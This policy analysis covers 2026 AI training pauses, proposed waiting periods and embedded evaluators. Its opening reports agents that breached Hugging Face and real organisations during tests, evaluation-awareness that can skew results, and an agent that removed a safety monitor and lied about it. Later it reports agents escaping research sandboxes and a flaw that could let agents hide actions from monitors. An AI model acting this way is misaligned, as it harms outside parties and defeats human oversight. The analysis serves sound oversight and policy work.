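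### Models under test, and agents that exceed their authority

All the tests of ability rely on a model behaving the same way under test as it does in ordinary use. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being evaluated, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising this. Engineers deliberately programmed Volkswagen cars to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model could produce a misleading result without anyone at the company intending it, so questioning staff or searching for incriminating emails might reveal nothing.

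In 2026, AI agents also took actions that no one had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In October, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI said that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

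Citing the incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claimed that the new model was much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries. The company's tests for this now include scenarios based on real incidents, but they are still its own tests, and it says they have limits.

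These incidents are a problem for any cap on what AI may do without approval. A developer decides whether to make a real reduction, substitute, reclassify or misreport. But an agent that exceeds its permissions can put an honest developer in breach without any such decision, and the approval log may not show the step because nobody was asked to approve it. Checking such a cap requires records of what the agent did, kept where the agent can't alter them. The July breaches also happened during evaluations, so a law that required more testing of dangerous abilities would have to require secure places to do it.

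### The case for thresholds anyway

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their colleagues make a case for autonomy thresholds that doesn't depend on precise measurement. They think progress towards fully automated AI research is real, but are less sure how much it will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. If slowing down becomes necessary, they want government to specify in advance the level of automated research likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed the threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

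They argue largely for preparation, because a government that starts looking for a metric during an emergency will probably choose a bad one or resort to something cruder, such as a broad ban on data centres. They propose steps that would impose little burden even if automated research proved unimportant, and that wouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. These include whistleblower protection and legal duties to report incidents and explain how a company manages the risks of automated research. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether they involved a model in internal use, where most automated research takes place.

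Fist and colleagues would leave the publication of technical data on AI progress voluntary. That protects trade secrets, but a threshold depends on this data, and Anthropic's redactions show how little a company may be willing to publish. Confidential reporting to government could fill the gap. Fist and colleagues also admit that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, particularly if government applied the rules badly.

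The case for thresholds is strongest when they trigger closer inspection, as Heim and Koessler recommend for compute. METR's interval of 1.5× to 2.8× is too wide to show whether a company has broken a 2× limit, and lawyers could argue about the baseline for years. But that interval would be precise enough for a rule that sent in inspectors once the best estimate passed 1.5×.

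## Pauses and limits that AI companies set themselves

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training, although no law required it. These episodes show what a limit on training looks like in practice, including how much other work continues alongside it. But a company that sets its own limit can choose one it can tolerate and lift it when it likes, so the episodes don't show how a company behaves when a limit is forced on it.

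### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. On 18 August, in an announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company described a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment and a separate hold on its largest planned RL run. The hold was still in force that day, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

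OpenAI also wrote that, immediately after the attack, it had paused some use of its frontier models inside its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. Customers kept their service, and tbreak noted that OpenAI's data centre in the United Arab Emirates would continue to process users' queries.

Outsiders could not check any of this. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it was probably over before the public heard about it. Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release". Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased by the announcement but said the follow-through would matter.

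OpenAI's new monitoring rules may matter more than the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that staff must then stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore misbehave for about an hour before anyone had to stop it. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI has to keep using this extra compute, and an inspector with access to its computing records could check that it does.

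### OpenAI's September pause

The second pause has also ended. OpenAI's September statement, as quoted by the Press Trust of India, covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Press reports often called this a pause in training, omitting evaluation and inference. But if "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, the pause was also narrower than the headlines suggested, and OpenAI could have continued ordinary pretraining, which uses no tools.

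OpenAI's later wording slightly supports the narrow reading, because it doesn't mention pretraining. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Accounts of the cause differ too. OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* connects it with wider reports of agents escaping control, including some that had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. Both may have played a part. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the configuration incident to 2 September, but the correct date is probably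 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and the company fixed these before it restarted. It also barred internet access during frontier training. These steps would be a change in conduct, but the evidence for them comes from OpenAI, which announced the restart three weeks after it happened.

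The cloud companies that rent computing power to OpenAI might have seen whether its use fell for 11 days, but none is known to have published a figure.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said no safety incident had caused it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company wanted better security and alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic says it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

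Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and said that more than 100 others would follow. But smaller research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In the terms used for caps, this is substitution. It could make up for much of the lost time, since most of the published innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed far less compute than a frontier training run.

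AI companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and restricted Mythos to approved organisations. An Anthropic manager told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. One critic on social media suggested that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The best evidence against that is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. In it, the company said it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did choose to delay. The filing doesn't show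 whether the run would otherwise have started on time.

### What happened to earlier promises

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants a law partly because he thinks a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. The record on such commitments gives his view some support.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest check of whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. From 2023 onwards, sixteen companies promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, test their models before release and protect the weights. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little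 over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, for fear of helping thieves, just as a New York employer that posts no audit might have no hiring tool to audit. But more than three years after making the promise, Anthropic was delaying a training run because it wanted to protect its weights better, which suggests the commitment was harder to meet than its one-line wording implied.

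A company can also drop a commitment it has made. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has since written that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a commitment to pause that depends on a significant lead may seldom apply.

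Anthropic had made such a change before. Its 2023 policy divided models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without fully defining level 4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did define the abilities that would require level 4. The company had not published the detailed warning-sign tests that the original promise included.

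Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run, so a company can hold back without having promised to. The old pledge had the advantage that outsiders could say in advance what would break it. They can't do that with the current delay, because it lasts until Anthropic decides that its security and alignment are good enough.

The rewritten policy may soon be tested. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus this autumn that it might "imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

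### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. The law would limit how quickly AI can help improve itself, and would tie advances in capability to advances in safeguards.

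For the last of these, UA.News explains, Amodei considers limiting the compute that companies spend on increasing ability. He wants a legal speed limit, but instead of a compute cap he prefers a rule that would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards. A regulator would choose the levels.

Under Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement, a significantly more powerful model could not help improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days. The responsible agency could extend the wait considerably, and safety and compliance work would have narrow exemptions. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" (The Standard, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*), it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable.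 Alignment, safety and security research are exempt, and Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. To see how strong the wait's effect would be, suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and can use its previous model for research throughout.

| Waiting period | Share of the 120 days when the newest model may help | Most generations a year, if each must help build the next |
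|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No limit from the rule |
| 14 days | 88% | 26 |
| 60 days | 50% | 6 |
| 90 days | 25% | 4 |

If the newest model makes research 30% faster than the previous one does, a 60-day wait lowers the average speed of research by about 12%, and a 14-day wait by less than 3%. If the newest model doubles the speed, the 60-day wait lowers the average by 25% and the 14-day wait by 6%. The rule therefore slows research more when each model helps more in building the next, which is when its supporters most want it to. The right-hand column matters if AI makes development much faster. A 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, far more than any company trains now, so Anthropic's present rule would hardly restrain runaway AI development.

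### What counts as new, frontier or safety work

To make a real reduction, a company would keep the new model out of capabilities research and accept slower progress. It could instead compensate by running the previous model for longer on each problem, or by saving the experiments that most needed the new model for day 15. If the law bound only a model's maker, rival companies might use each other's newest models in the meantime.

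Reclassification looks easier, because the main terms are all open to dispute. Training has no obvious end, since developers keep adjusting a model after its main run. A company could start the 14-day wait early by declaring a model finished and treating the remaining work as minor updates. It could also use an unfinished version of the model for research before the wait began.

The word "significantly" in Amodei's proposal raises a similar difficulty. If a model had to be 20% better than the last one to trigger a waiting period, five successive models, each 15% better than the one before, would double the ability of the company's models without triggering one. Measuring each model against the last one that had completed a wait would fix this, but the regulator would still need a reliable measure of ability.

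"Frontier" could mean the best model in the world, in the United States or at a particular company. Under the first meaning, a company slightly behind Google could use each new model immediately. A framework that Anthropic published in June would avoid ranking models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with no sales and a research budget of $900 million would fall outside it, however capable its models were.

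The safety exemption is probably the hardest part to police. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, but also makes it a better research assistant. An engineer who asks the new model to find security holes in the training software may get faster software as well. Banning such work for 60 days would be perverse, because people need to study a new model to make it safe. But Anthropic currently decides for itself which projects qualify for the exemption. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge this but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which jobs used the model.

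To misreport, a company would have to falsify that log. It could make this harder by keeping a new model's weights on a separate cluster and giving only its safety staff access until the wait was over. An evaluator could then check who had access instead of judging the purpose of every job, although safety staff could still pass on what they learned. Anthropic says it already uses isolated clusters for its most sensitive models.

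### Too weak, or too much power

Writing in thezvi, Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but finds Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". He objects mainly that a company could satisfy the required risk reports and tests without becoming safer, because nobody has explained what would make them effective. Tech Trenches responds to the 14-day rule with Amodei's own statement, from the same essay, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

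Other critics fear the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will end up protecting those companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to seek "regulatory capture". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. They may well, but their proposals could still favour Anthropic.

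The charge of regulatory capture is stronger for testing and embedded evaluators than for the waiting period. Testing costs a small company a larger share of its budget, whereas a wait does the most harm to a company whose new model is much better than its old one, which could easily be Anthropic. Foreign competitors are a bigger problem than capture, because an American law wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories. Amodei proposes blocking those laboratories' access to chips and foreign data centres so that American companies can slow down without falling behind.

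A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which leaked in October, would have given officials much less discretion. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Le Pogam might prefer such limits on the state, but a regulator bound by them would struggle to pace development, because the purpose of pacing is to act before anyone can prove that a disaster is imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, and after the leak Anthropic promised to revise that part. Amodei's essay favours a federal minimum that states could exceed.

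Hyperdimensional, whose writer now works at OpenAI but speaks only for himself, raises a different objection. He would support laws that keep people in control of AI development, but he worries that fear of self-improvement will lead governments to restrict the ordinary use of AI as a research tool. A waiting period does restrict that use, because it applies no matter how closely people supervise the new model.

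### What embedded evaluators have seen

In September, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The Indian Express reported that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as internal risk teams. They were to check whether Anthropic followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. OpenAI promised to match this.

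Evaluators have already seen information that outsiders could not, including the internal data behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when they published in October.

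Mowshowitz credits the companies for letting evaluators in, but says they get less access than employees, mostly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator checking the 14-day rule would soon face this limit, since the relevant records show what each research team is working on.

No evaluator is known to have publicly confirmed the dates of OpenAI's pauses or of Anthropic's delay, or to have checked the 14-day rule. The six METR employees who now have access at Anthropic may be able to check that rule when the company next trains a model that advances the frontier. To confirm that the wait slowed research, they would also need to know how Anthropic had planned to use the model during those 14 days.
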